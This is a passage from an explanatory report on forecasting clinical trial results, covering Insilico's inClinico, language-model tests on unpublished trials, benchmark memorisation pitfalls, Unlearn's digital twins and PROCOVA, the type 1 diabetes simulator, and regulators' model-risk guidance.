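In its main test, Insilico imitated forecasting by training its models on trials from 1995 to 2017 and testing them on trials that reported results between 2018 and 2021. It measured performance by AUC (area under the curve). An AUC of 88% means that the model scores a randomly chosen successful trial above a randomly chosen failed one 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

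| Phase 2 trials | AUC, all three scores | AUC, target score alone | Rough share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| First drug of its kind | 72% | 70% | 66% |

The last column is an estimate for the combined score. It assumes that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

Nearly all of the model's accuracy came from the target score. Adding information about the trial's design and patients raised the AUC by only 4 points, and by 2 points for drugs with a new mechanism. That fits the evidence that most drugs fail for biological reasons. Hammerbacher, of the company Related Sciences, also got useful forecasts from evidence about targets and diseases alone. The top 2% of target–disease pairs identified by his team's method were up to four or five times as likely to advance beyond Phase 2. Patients' characteristics may still matter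 more than these results suggest, because registry entries describe patients only in broad terms.

The 16-point drop for new mechanisms suggests much of the overall score came from knowing how similar drugs had done. Insilico points out that inClinico predicted the success of LNP023, the first drug of its kind for a rare blood disease, without prior clinical evidence on its mechanism. But a company can choose which successes to highlight, so the 72% is more informative.

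AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. A model that gave every success a 90% probability and every failure 89% would have a perfect AUC, but an investor who relied on those probabilities would lose a lot of money.

Some leakage is possible too. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that Insilico used the language model GPT-3.5 to extract biological targets from publications. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on text up to 2021, so the training data overlaps with the test period. If GPT-3.5 only extracted target names, the risk of leakage is small.

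### Fourteen dated forecasts

In 2022, Insilico also posted predictions for more than 40 Phase 2 trials at small and medium-sized biotech companies before the results were known. Borfitz reports that 14 of these trials had results by August 2023 and that inClinico had predicted 11 of them correctly, or 79%.

With only 14 trials, the 95% confidence interval for inClinico's accuracy runs from 49% to 95%. Coin flips would get at least 11 right about 3% of the time, so pure luck is unlikely. But someone who predicted failure every time would be right 72% of the time, based on Citeline's Phase 2 data, and at that rate would at least match inClinico's score 42% of the time.

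The forecasts are harder to interpret because Insilico counted one as correct if the company's share price moved in the right direction, and other news can move a share price on the same day. Biogen's shares ended up higher after both TOPAZ trials failed, so BioinvestGPT's forecast of failure would have counted as wrong by Insilico's method.

Insilico also placed virtual bets on the shares using options, contracts that pay out if a price moves far enough. The bets returned 35% over nine months, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they involved no real money and a few large gains on options can outweigh many losses.

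The first 14 results may not be typical, because companies often publish bad results late or mention them only in a quarterly filing. The other trials, more than 26 of them, would now be a better test, but inClinico's product page lists no prospective validation after July 2022.

Insilico has since turned to language models. In January 2026 it launched Science MMAI Gym, a service that trains other organisations' models for drug discovery, including forecasting Phase 2 results (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company says the training raised one model's F1 score on ClinBench, the company's own test, but gives no figures. In a webinar summary, Insilico Medicine also says a small trained model beat OpenAI's GPT-5 at such forecasts "in specific scenarios".

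Insilico Medicine also sells a service that tests other firms' models. The company argues that most public benchmarks are unreliable because models have memorised the answers. That is a fair complaint, but outsiders can't check scores on a private test like ClinBench.

### Language models on unpublished results

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful public test, in *CT Open*. They assembled two sets of randomised drug trials, 554 in total, whose results first became public after 31 January 2025 for one set and 31 August 2025 for the other. They wrote 1,462 questions about these trials, mostly about whether the treatment did significantly better than the control on a particular measurement.

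To make sure that no results had appeared earlier, the researchers ran several automated searches of papers, press releases, blog posts and financial statements, and dropped any trial for which they found results. They also checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each. They found nothing for 49. For the other, they found a LinkedIn post with a blurry photo of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results, so they removed that trial.

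For comparison, they trained two conventional programs on 7,292 older trials. One was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, and the other was a simple neural network. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of successful trials predicted correctly and the percentage of failed trials predicted correctly. A forecaster that gives the same answer every time scores 50%, even if most trials have that outcome.

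| Forecaster | Better than control? January set | Better than control? August set | Endpoint met? January set | Endpoint met? August set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Random forest | 64% | 62% | 72% | 66% |
| Neural network | 58% | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 74% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-5 with similar past trials | 72% | 74% | 78% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 80% | 58% |
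| Claude Opus 4.5 with similar past trials | 70% | 74% | 82% | 63% |

More than three-quarters of the questions are about whether a drug beats its control. The language models clearly did better than guessing on these, and beat the better conventional program by about 5 to 8 points. On whether a trial met an endpoint, they did better in the January set but worse in the August set. There are only about 80 endpoint questions in the January set and 146 in the August set, so chance alone could easily shift a score by 5 points.

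The models had some ability to predict trial results, but they were not much better than a program that uses only a trial's phase, size and other basic features. They date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Giving a model about 15 similar completed trials with their results usually helped a little. The model's mistakes often came from overlooking differences between trials. In one case, a model found a comparable earlier trial, MARVEL, but missed that the new trial was enrolling exactly the patients MARVEL had excluded. In preliminary experiments, adding animal and observational studies made the forecasts worse. Mechanistic simulations of new drugs often rely on such evidence, but the forecasts may have worsened only because the language models used it badly.

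*DeepImagine* (2026) tries to fix the problem of overlooked differences. It starts from a similar trial with a known result and changes one thing at a time, such as the drug, the number of patients or the outcome measure. After each change, the language model predicts how the result would change. The paper reports that models trained this way do substantially better than models trained to predict the outcome in one step. It also reports that 50.45% of 14,451 recent Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials with posted results missed their primary objectives, so always predicting failure would be right only about half the time on trials like these.

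Good forecasts don't guarantee good decisions. *TrialAgentBench* (Clifton, 2026) tested 24 AI models on analysing simulated trials and running fictional drug programmes with limited time and money. The best models analysed trial data almost as well as a method built with knowledge of how the data were generated. But when running whole programmes, the best model achieved only 48% of the value that a developer who knew the truth would have, compared with 58% for a developer following fixed rules.

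### High scores for the wrong reasons

A language model can predict the results of past trials well because its training data described them. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, asked three models whether 250 published cancer trials had met their primary endpoints. Given only the title of each paper, the models were right 79% to 88% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering yes, though some titles reveal the result. Given only the paper's DOI, an online identifier that doesn't describe the trial, they were right 63% to 67% of the time, though only the 67% is clearly above the 58% baseline.

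One way to detect memorisation is to compare a model's accuracy on trials reported before and after its training data ends. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the later trials. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) made this comparison for a related task, ranking possible drug targets for a disease. The AUC changed by less than one percentage point (95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 2.1), so memory apparently contributed little. The result may not apply to trial outcomes, which are easier to memorise because newspapers and journals report them in a single sentence.

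A before-and-after comparison also needs a model that can't have been trained on either set of results. Wang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.5's training data ran past the January date, and suggest that memorization may explain why it did so well on that set compared with other models. Its score on endpoint questions fell from 80% to 58% in the August set. But GPT-5, which the researchers don't flag as contaminated, fell almost as much, from 78% to 58%, so most of the fall probably comes from harder questions in the August set.

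Recognising the sponsor is a different problem, because the sponsor's name is legitimate information. In 2011 the journalist Adam Feuerstein and the oncologist Mark Ratain looked at 59 Phase 3 cancer trials. Success came in none of the 21 trials run by companies worth less than $300 million, 21 of the 27 run by companies worth over $1 billion, and two of the other 11. A forecaster who predicted success only for companies worth over $1 billion would have been right about 51 of the 59, or 86%, without knowing what any of the drugs did. That is as good as BioinvestGPT's record of six out of seven. The rule would surely do worse on new trials, since Feuerstein and Ratain found the pattern in these same 59, but it shows how much a model can gain from the sponsor's name.

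An investor comparing companies might be happy with such a model, but it would be useless to a drug company choosing between ten of its own drugs, which all have the same sponsor. Researchers can test whether a model relies on the sponsor by hiding the sponsor's name, or by checking whether the model still ranks drugs correctly within one company.

Finally, a model can get a high F1 score by learning that most trials in a dataset succeed. Wizwand's *Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction on TOP (Phase III)*, a table of scores on a widely used benchmark, lists an F1 score of 83.9% for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Its AUC was 50.5%, so it ranked trials about as well as chance would. Its precision of 72.4% implies that it predicted success for nearly every trial. HINT, a neural network that combines data on the drug, the disease and the eligibility criteria, had a slightly lower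 F1 score of 83.4% but a higher AUC of 56.1%.

A thesis-length study, *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025), has a similar problem. When its model predicted success in Phase 2, it was right 85% of the time. But the study's other figures imply that about 79% of the Phase 2 trials in the test succeeded, by its definition of success. The model also missed more than 60% of the successes.

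Complicated methods don't reliably beat simple ones either. *ClinicalReTrial* (2026) compared several methods on TrialBench, the collection of datasets from Nanjing University. The methods had to predict whether a trial would succeed or would fail because of recruitment, safety or efficacy. Logistic regression had a higher AUC than HINT in every phase, including 62% against 47% in Phase 3.

Language models may have the opposite bias to the one Biogen's Diana Gallagher described. Journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so a model trained on published papers may predict too many successes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a test of this on 200 to 500 completed trials, but the test has not yet been run. Yu (2024) compared language models with HINT and found them weak at predicting negative outcomes.

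### What experts and share prices predict

Expecting a program to be nearly perfect would be unfair if the best human forecasters do little better than chance. In a study published in 2022, researchers led by Jonathan Kimmelman at McGill University surveyed 740 investigators about their own newly registered trials. For the trials that later reported results, the investigators' predictions of whether the trial would meet its primary endpoint had a Brier score of 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. In an earlier study by the same group, 137 cancer specialists forecast the results of six Phase 3 trials and also did no better than this baseline.

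Investigators who can tell good trials from bad can still score 0.25 if they are too optimistic. Suppose half of all trials have a 30% chance of success and half have a 70% chance, and an investigator can tell them apart perfectly but is always 20 points too optimistic, so the forecasts are 50% and 90%. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an expected Brier score of 0.21, and the optimism adds 0.2² = 0.04, which gives 0.25. The Kimmelman group found that investigators were too optimistic but had some ability to tell good trials from bad, so subtracting a fixed amount from their forecasts might have been a simple way to improve them.

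Share prices might be better informed, since investors have money at stake and can weigh the opinions of many people. Rothenstein and colleagues had earlier analysed the same 59 cancer trials that Feuerstein and Ratain used. They found that share prices rose by an average of 13.7% in the 120 trading days before a positive result was announced, and fell by 0.7% before a negative one. Investors may have judged the drugs well, or some may have had inside information. The average rise doesn't show how often investors were right about individual trials.

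Turning a share price into a probability also requires guessing what investors think the shares would be worth if the drug succeeded and if it failed. If a small company's shares trade at $10, and investors think they would be worth $25 if its only drug succeeded and $4 if it failed, the price implies a chance of success of (10 − 4) / (25 − 4), or about 29%. If the shares would be worth only $18 after a success, the same price implies 43%. For a company the size of Novartis, the effect of one drug is usually too small to separate from everything else that moves the price.

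A prediction market would avoid these guesses. People would trade a contract that pays $1 if a trial meets its primary endpoint, so a price of 30 cents would mean roughly a 30% chance. There is little published evidence on how accurate such markets are for drug trials. An obscure drug might attract few traders, and some of them could be employees who had seen the data.

### Has simulation beaten reading?

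Nobody appears to have published a comparison between a patient simulation and a model that forecasts from text alone, with both predicting the same trials before the results were known. So there is no good evidence that simulation is better.

QuantHealth claims 88% accuracy in Phase 2, while the best language models in CT Open scored about 74% on the main question. This difference could come entirely from how the predictions were tested and scored. QuantHealth chose its own trials, and some of its tests were retrospective. CT Open also includes questions about individual measurements, some of them secondary. In addition, ordinary accuracy is easier to raise than balanced accuracy when most trials have the same outcome.

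A fair test would use a few hundred trials that haven't reported yet, chosen by someone outside the firms. Each forecaster would give a probability for the primary endpoint and lock it before the first result:

- a company that simulates patients;
- a language model that reads the public record, including everything the simulation used;
- the same language model with the simulation's output added;
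- a simple formula based on phase, disease and the size of the sponsor.

The third entrant matters because a simulation could be less accurate than the language model and still be useful. If adding the simulation's output improved the language model's Brier score, the simulation would contain information that the language model had not obtained from text alone.

Testing all forecasters on the same trials makes the comparison more efficient, because only the trials on which two forecasters disagree help show which is more accurate. Suppose the simulation is right 80% of the time and the language model 70%, and they disagree on 30% of trials. Then the simulation is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference would require about 68 disagreements, or roughly 230 trials.

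That is a realistic number, since each of CT Open's first two sets had at least 240 trials. Wang and colleagues planned to run a new round every quarter, starting with one that closed to entries on 31 May 2026. Anyone can enter with any method, so simulation companies could take part without a special study. The organisers would only need to collect probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers.

The test should include plenty of drugs with new mechanisms and report their results separately. For a drug like evolocumab, a reader can copy the result of an earlier trial, so a simulation can do little better. Simulation should be most useful where no similar trial exists, which is also where inClinico's AUC fell to 72%. But the equations or knowledge graph for a new mechanism come from the same literature that the language model uses. For pelacarsen, the simulation and the language model would probably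 both have relied on the genetic evidence and predicted success.

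## Unlearn's digital twins: simulated outcomes inside a real trial

Forecasters have to estimate how well a drug works, and most of them got this wrong for pelacarsen. Unlearn's digital twins don't require that estimate because they predict only how each participant in a real trial would fare on the control treatment. These predictions can reduce the number of patients needed to test whether the drug works.

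### How PROCOVA works

Unlearn's method is prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. A covariate is a characteristic, such as age, that statisticians account for when comparing the two arms. PROCOVA adds the twin's prediction as another covariate. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed the method in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), and *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) explains the statistics. PROCOVA has five steps.

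1. **Train the model.** Unlearn uses data on people who received a placebo or standard care in past trials, and on people in observational studies. Its model for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, learned from more than 13,600 people, according to Unlearn's *The scientific intelligence layer for clinical development*.
2. **Plan the trial.** Statisticians measure how closely the predictions match real outcomes in patients the model hasn't seen. They use the result to decide how many people to enrol.
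3. **Lock the model.** Nobody may change it once outcomes from the new trial start to arrive.
4. **Score each participant.** From measurements taken before treatment, the model generates many possible futures on the control treatment, as *Digital Twin Generators for Disease Modeling* (2024) describes. Their average is the participant's prognostic score.
5. **Add the score to the final analysis.** The statisticians fit a regression to the real outcomes:

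outcome = a + τ × treatment + b × score + error

Treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for the control, so τ is the drug's effect. The coefficient b measures how closely outcomes followed the scores. A participant's score does not depend on how well the drug works. In its slides, Unlearn (2025) says the prediction "does not require modeling the novel treatment".

The score helps because patients differ so much. Suppose one Alzheimer's patient on the drug worsens by 8 points and another on placebo worsens by 4. On those numbers alone, the drug looks harmful, but if the patients' twins had predicted declines of 10 and 4, the first patient did 2 points better than expected and the second did as expected.

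### How many patients it saves

If the scores have a correlation of r with the outcomes, the unexplained variance falls to 1 − r² of its original value. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to that variance, so r = 0.5 allows 25% fewer patients for the same power, such as 300 per arm instead of 400.

Companies often prefer to shrink only the control arm, because patients would rather get the drug. A trial with 400 people on the drug then needs 400 × (1 − r²) / (1 + r²) controls to keep the same precision. If r = 0.5, that is 240 controls.

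| Correlation r | Variance left | Saving if both arms shrink | Saving in the control arm if only that shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 16% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 49% | 66% |

The last column looks better than it is. A control arm that is 40% smaller means only 20% fewer patients overall.

A company can also keep every patient and use the twins to increase the trial's power. In a trial with 75 patients per arm, about the size of del-desiran's, a drug with a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations has a 45% chance of showing a significant benefit. If the twins' predictions correlate with actual outcomes at r = 0.5, adjusting for them raises that chance to 56%. A drug with no effect would still have only a 2.5% chance.

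All these figures compare PROCOVA with an analysis that ignores patients' characteristics, but many trials already adjust for a few of them. Suppose patients' symptom scores at the start of a trial have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome. Adjusting for those scores leaves 84% of the variance, while adjusting for a digital twin's prediction with a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. PROCOVA then reduces the variance by 25% compared with no adjustment, but by only 11% (1 − 0.75/0.84) compared with adjusting for the symptom score. The EMA asks companies to justify using PROCOVA instead of this simpler adjustment.

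### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose the twins predict that patients will worsen by 7 points on average, but care has improved since the model's training data was collected, and patients now worsen by only 5. Suppose also that the drug does nothing. Randomisation puts similar patients in both arms, so the twins overestimate the decline by about 2 points in both, and the difference between the arms is still about zero. If the scores are pure noise, b is close to zero and the scores barely affect the result. This is why the EMA concluded that PROCOVA's control of false positives doesn't depend on how good the model is.

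If the company drops the control arm, gives everyone the drug and compares the patients with their twins, the model's average error becomes part of the estimated drug effect. If patients on a useless drug worsen by 5 points and the model predicted 7, the drug seems to prevent 2 points of decline. Yang points out that nobody can measure that error from the trial itself, because it has no control patients.

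Enrolling more people makes this worse. If the differences between patients and their twins have a standard deviation of 8 points, a trial of 50 people has a 42% chance of finding a significant benefit that doesn't exist, and a trial of 200 has a 94% chance.

Errors like this are realistic. LILAC's placebo patients responded less often than TOPAZ's, so if Biogen had used them to simulate TOPAZ's control arm, litifilimab would have looked better than it did against the actual control arm.

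Unlearn offers twins as a substitute control group where randomisation isn't feasible. Zhuang, Bertolini and Walsh, all from Unlearn, tested this on Huntington's disease and ALS trials. They reported up to 50% less variance than with matching, which compares treated patients with similar untreated ones. But lower variance doesn't correct a biased prediction. In the 50-patient example, halving the variance would raise the chance of a false success from 42% to 71%. For a very rare disease, a simulated control group may still be better than none, but a biased model would bias the result, which doesn't happen with PROCOVA.

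A poor model can reduce a PROCOVA trial's power if the company has already cut enrolment in the expectation of a good one. Suppose the company plans for 80% power, assumes a correlation of 0.5 and enrols 25% fewer patients. If the true correlation is 0.3, the power is only 72%. This makes the trial more likely to miss a drug that works, without raising the risk that a useless one looks good.

### Savings in Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and ALS

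Most of the evidence comes from finished trials that researchers reanalysed with twins. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025) covers AWARE, a Phase 2 trial of AbbVie's Alzheimer's drug tilavonemab with 453 patients. The twins' scores had correlations of 0.36 and 0.305 with two measures of decline after 96 weeks. The researchers, from AbbVie and Unlearn, estimated that the trial could have used 5–10% fewer patients.

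Unlearn's chief executive gave a higher figure for the same trial, 13% (Herne, in *Real Trials, Real Impact*), and the company's website now gives 17%. These analyses may have used different outcomes or versions of the model. Under the formula, though, correlations of 0.305 and 0.36 allow a reduction of 9–13%, and 17% would need a correlation of about 0.41. Tilavonemab didn't slow the disease in AWARE, and at most, twins could have helped AbbVie learn that with fewer patients.

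Kusiak, Mak‐McCully and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction, powering secondary endpoints or subgroups*, simulated a trial of donanemab, an approved Alzheimer's drug. They had no data from the real trial's patients, so they took similar people from Unlearn's database, divided them at random into two groups and added the drug's published effect to one. The reduction in sample size they found applies to the real trial only if its patients' outcomes were as predictable as those of the people in the database.

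In *Boosting Clinical Trial Power in Parkinson’s Disease with AI-Generated Digital Twins* (2024), Murray, Kusiak and colleagues used data on more than 2,100 people. They trained the model on four-fifths of them, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone. Digital twins raised power from 80% to 87–88% for movement symptoms after a year. Unlearn's *Unlocking Smarter Parkinson’s Disease Trials with Digital Twins* (2025) expresses such gains as reductions in trial size.

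| Data | Fewer patients overall | Smaller control arm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWARE, Alzheimer's, Phase 2 | 5–10% | – | Wang and colleagues |
| AWARE, later figures | 17% | 25% | Unlearn |
| Three Phase 3 Alzheimer's trials | – | 33% | Unlearn |
| Simulated donanemab trial | – | Up to 24% | Kusiak and colleagues |
| Parkinson's, Phase 2 | Up to 23% | Up to 38% | Unlearn |
| Parkinson's, Phase 3 | Up to 12% | Up to 22% | Unlearn |
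| Phase 3 ALS trial of ceftriaxone, 513 patients | 18% (92 people) | – | Unlearn |

The two Parkinson's columns probably show the same gain in two ways, since under the formulas a 23% cut in total enrollment is equivalent to a 37% cut in the control arm alone.

The Parkinson's studies also used a Bayesian version of PROCOVA, which treats historical data as evidence about the new trial's patients. This can further reduce the number of patients needed, but it weakens the protection against a bad model. Unlearn wrote in its application to the EMA that methods that borrow from earlier studies in this way can't strictly control the false positive rate.

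*Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) reports a more demanding check. The researchers used historical data to calculate what share of participants digital twins would make unnecessary, then removed that share at random from a finished Alzheimer's trial. The analysis with twins was still at least as precise as the one without them, so the predicted reduction held in that trial.

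The saving may not require advanced AI, and simple methods are easier for regulators to check. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review, puts the savings in companies' Alzheimer's reanalyses at roughly 9–15% and reports that an independent method of looking up similar past patients did about as well. *A digital twin methodology using real patient data for sample size reduction* describes a method of this kind, in which a participant's "twins" are real people from a database.

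### What the regulators said

In September 2022, the EMA issued an opinion accepting PROCOVA for the main analysis of Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials with continuous outcomes, meaning measurements on a scale. Del-desiran's hand opening time would qualify, but heart attacks in the pelacarsen trial and the yes-or-no SRI-4 response in lupus would not. PROCOVA might still have helped little with del-desiran, because hand opening time was a new measure and few past control patients would have had it recorded.

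The EMA did not approve Unlearn's models or any general procedure for building one. Each company has to show that the predictions work in the disease it is studying. The agency warned that complex models can overfit, learning quirks of the training data that don't recur in new patients. It also noted that Unlearn's demonstration on an Alzheimer's trial left out people who had dropped out, which would be unacceptable in a real submission.

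Unlearn multiplies the correlation by a "deflation factor" before calculating the number of patients, in case the correlation is too optimistic. It used 0.9 for Alzheimer's, but the EMA saw no clear rationale for that choice. Unlearn then proposed a factor near 1 for a model with extensive outside testing, and perhaps 0.5 for one built and checked on the same data. If the correlation is 0.5, a factor of 0.9 reduces the number of patients by 20%, while a factor of 0.5 reduces it by 6%.

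The US regulator, the FDA, declined to admit PROCOVA to a pilot programme for new methods because existing FDA guidance already covered it. In comments reproduced in *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology* (Fisher, 2024), the FDA said the adjustment is valid if the score comes from independent data, but "may or may not" be more precise than ordinary adjustment. It also said it is usually good practice to calculate the sample size as if there were no adjustment. A company that followed this advice would gain statistical power from digital twins but wouldn't enrol fewer patients.

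European regulators' statisticians were even less enthusiastic when they met industry colleagues in May 2026, according to minutes from EFSPI (2026), a federation of drug-industry statisticians. They had seen few submissions with such scores, disliked that nobody can interpret them, and doubted whether companies should cut enrolment because of covariates at all. The industry side asked why a score has to be interpretable if it is used only to improve precision. That seems a fair reply, since randomisation protects the result whether or not anyone can interpret the score.

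The regulators' other concern, that a smaller trial could miss side effects, is harder to answer. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 200, the chance of at least one case appearing is 87% with 400 people on the drug and 78% with 300. Shrinking only the control arm avoids this loss but leaves fewer untreated patients for comparison. It also makes the arms unequal in size, which can slightly raise the false-positive rate if the scores fit one arm better than the other. The EMA accepts a standard statistical correction for that.

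### Trials that use twins now

Companies have started to plan new trials around the method. Unlearn says an unnamed large drug company built a 20% reduction into the design of an early-stage ALS trial. Herne wrote in 2025 that the FDA had given positive feedback on a Phase 2b/3 study that was about to start. No Phase 3 trial with a PROCOVA-based sample size appears to have reported results yet, so the savings in the table are still estimates of what companies could have saved.

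Other recent projects depend more on the model. In 2025 the Belgian company remynd used twins to interpret a small Phase 2a Alzheimer's trial (Unlearn, 2025). In November 2026 Structure Therapeutics hired Unlearn to analyse a finished extension study of its obesity pill aleniglipron (Corbit, 2026). The study was open-label, so if the twins stand in for a missing placebo group, errors in their predicted outcomes will affect the result. Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft are studying whether twins could replace or supplement control groups, starting with lung disease (movetheneedle.news, 2026).

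### Twins built on language models

Unlearn builds its models specifically for medical measurements over time. Researchers at Roche and several universities instead adapted a general type of AI. In *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins*, Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues (2025) turned patients' records into text and trained a medical language model to continue them. Their system, DT-GPT, generates 30 forecasts for each patient and averages them.

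They compared it with 14 other methods on patients it hadn't seen. The errors below are in standard deviations, so an error of 0.5 means a typical prediction is off by half the normal spread between values.

| Patients in the dataset | Prediction | DT-GPT's error | Best rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,496 with lung cancer | Six blood measures, up to 13 weeks ahead | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 35,131 in intensive care | Three measures, next 24 hours | 0.59 | 0.60 |
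| 1,140 in an Alzheimer's study | Three cognitive scores, up to 24 months ahead | 0.47 | 0.48 |

DT-GPT had the lowest average error each time, but only by 1–3%, and the difference in Alzheimer's was not statistically significant. Linear regression, a far simpler method, had an average error of 0.49 for Alzheimer's. DT-GPT was also poor at predicting rare emergencies. Its AUC for dangerously low haemoglobin was 0.506, about the same as guessing.

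*OphthaDT* (Belligoli, Makarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later language model, from some of the same researchers, that predicts eyesight. The study used data from 3,220 patients in four Phase 3 trials covering two eye diseases. After 100 weeks, the language model explained 34% of the variation in one disease and 14% in the other, while a linear model explained 36% and 15%. This measure is close to the r² in Unlearn's formula, so either model would reduce the number of patients a trial needs by about the same amount. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because part of the variation the models explain comes from patients' starting eyesight, which trials can adjust for without a twin.

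Unlike Unlearn's twins, DT-GPT is also trained on data from patients on active treatment, and it correctly predicted lower haemoglobin on chemotherapy than on immunotherapy. The University of Melbourne's *AI tool creates ‘digital twins’ of patients to predict their future health* suggests that DT-GPT could simulate trial outcomes. But Makarov and colleagues tested it only on treatments that doctors already used, so the results don't show that it can forecast whether a new drug will work.

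## The diabetes simulator and what regulators accept

Regulators already accept simulated patients for some purposes. In 2008 the US regulator, the FDA, allowed researchers to test insulin-pump software on virtual patients instead of animals, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes built at the Universities of Virginia and Padova.

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients have to take insulin for life. Too little damages the body over years, and too much can cause a coma within hours. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and software decides the dose. Faulty software could kill someone, so it needs testing before anyone wears the device.

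### How the simulator works

The simulator has four parts, according to *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*: a patient, a glucose sensor, a controller and a pump. The patient is a set of equations that follow food from the stomach through the gut into the blood, and insulin from under the skin to where it acts. A much simplified version is:

rate of change of glucose = glucose from food + glucose from the liver − glucose used without insulin − S × insulin × glucose

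S is the patient's sensitivity to insulin. The controller receives only the sensor's glucose reading, which can be wrong. Injected insulin also takes time to work, so a controller that reacts to every reading may give a second dose before the first has taken effect.

The developers created 300 virtual patients: 100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults. Each has their own values for characteristics such as weight and daily insulin dose. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* explains that the modellers drew each patient's values from a joint distribution, which makes implausible patients rare.

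To see why the simulator needs both varied patients and imperfect devices, suppose the software aims for a glucose level of 110 mg/dL and gives one unit of insulin for every 50 mg/dL above that. The patient's true level is 160 mg/dL.

| Effect of one unit of insulin | Sensor reading | Dose | Final glucose level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers glucose by 50 | 160 (correct) | 1.0 | 110 |
| Lowers glucose by 50 | 190 (30 too high) | 1.6 | 80 |
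| Lowers glucose by 75 | 160 (correct) | 1.0 | 85 |
| Lowers glucose by 75 | 190 (30 too high) | 1.6 | 40 |

A sensitive patient with a bad sensor ends up with a blood glucose of 40 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The same patient is safe with a good sensor, and a typical patient is safe even with a bad one. *Diabetes Technology*, a review, reports that the program simulates 24 hours in under two seconds, so a developer could run all 300 patients through a day in under ten minutes.

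The simulator's developers compared it with measurements from people, and Balmus and colleagues report that the two agreed. But in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. In real patients, insulin sensitivity changes during the day, and glucose often rises before breakfast. The 2017 version added both effects, and its daily glucose curves closely matched data from patients' sensors.

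The FDA therefore accepted a model that left out known biology. That was reasonable for a first safety check, but a company couldn't have used the 2008 version to show that its software handles the early-morning rise in blood sugar.

### Why the FDA could accept it

Researchers can measure most of what the model calculates by taking blood every few minutes after a meal and using chemical tracers to distinguish glucose in the food from glucose made by the liver. The plaque equations in SIRIUS are much harder to check.

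Researchers can also check glucose predictions quickly. If the model predicts the wrong glucose level after lunch, they can find out that afternoon and test it again at dinner, whereas researchers testing a model of heart attacks may have to wait five years for one result.

The simulator also avoids the hardest part of forecasting a drug trial, which is predicting what a new drug will do. It tests the software that chooses the dose of insulin, a drug doctors have used for about a century and understand. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes how researchers later added degludec, a newer long-acting insulin. They first had to model how the body absorbs it, using data from people who took it, but the rest of the body model could stay the same. For del-desiran, by contrast, a modeller had to estimate how a new type of drug would affect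 a muscle.

Finally, human trials still had to follow, so a mistake would probably be found before it reached many patients. *Diabetes Technology* warns that software that works well in the simulator may not work well in people, and recommends using simulations to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. The FDA cleared Control-IQ, a controller that grew out of research at the University of Virginia, in 2019 after a six-month randomised trial with 168 people. The simulator replaced animal tests, which are an imperfect guide to human diabetes, so it didn't have to be as reliable as a human trial.

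Researchers still use the simulator this way. In 2026, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested new control software on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children as a step before human research.

### Context of use and model risk

The FDA accepted the simulator for a particular job, and its current guidance also considers models for particular jobs. In January 2026 the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together regulators and drugmakers from around the world, finished a guideline on evidence from models. The FDA published the US version in June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). Its nonbinding recommendations cover mechanistic models as well as AI, so they would apply to results from BioinvestGPT, QuantHealth and Nova In Silico if a company submitted them to a regulator.

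A company starts with the question it wants to answer. It then describes the context of use, which covers what the model will do to help answer that question, what data went into it, and what other evidence there is. For example, the company might say it will use the model to choose between two doses for a Phase 3 trial. Saying only that it has a validated model of heart disease would be too vague.

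The company then rates model influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high, and justifies each rating. Model influence is how much weight the model carries compared with the other evidence, and it is generally high if the model is the only evidence. The consequence rating depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Together the two ratings give the model risk, which is low if both are low and high if both are high. If they differ, the company has to argue for a risk rating, which the higher of the two may determine.

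The same model can therefore be low-risk in one context and high-risk in another. The ratings below are illustrations and don't come from a regulator.

| Use of a model | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
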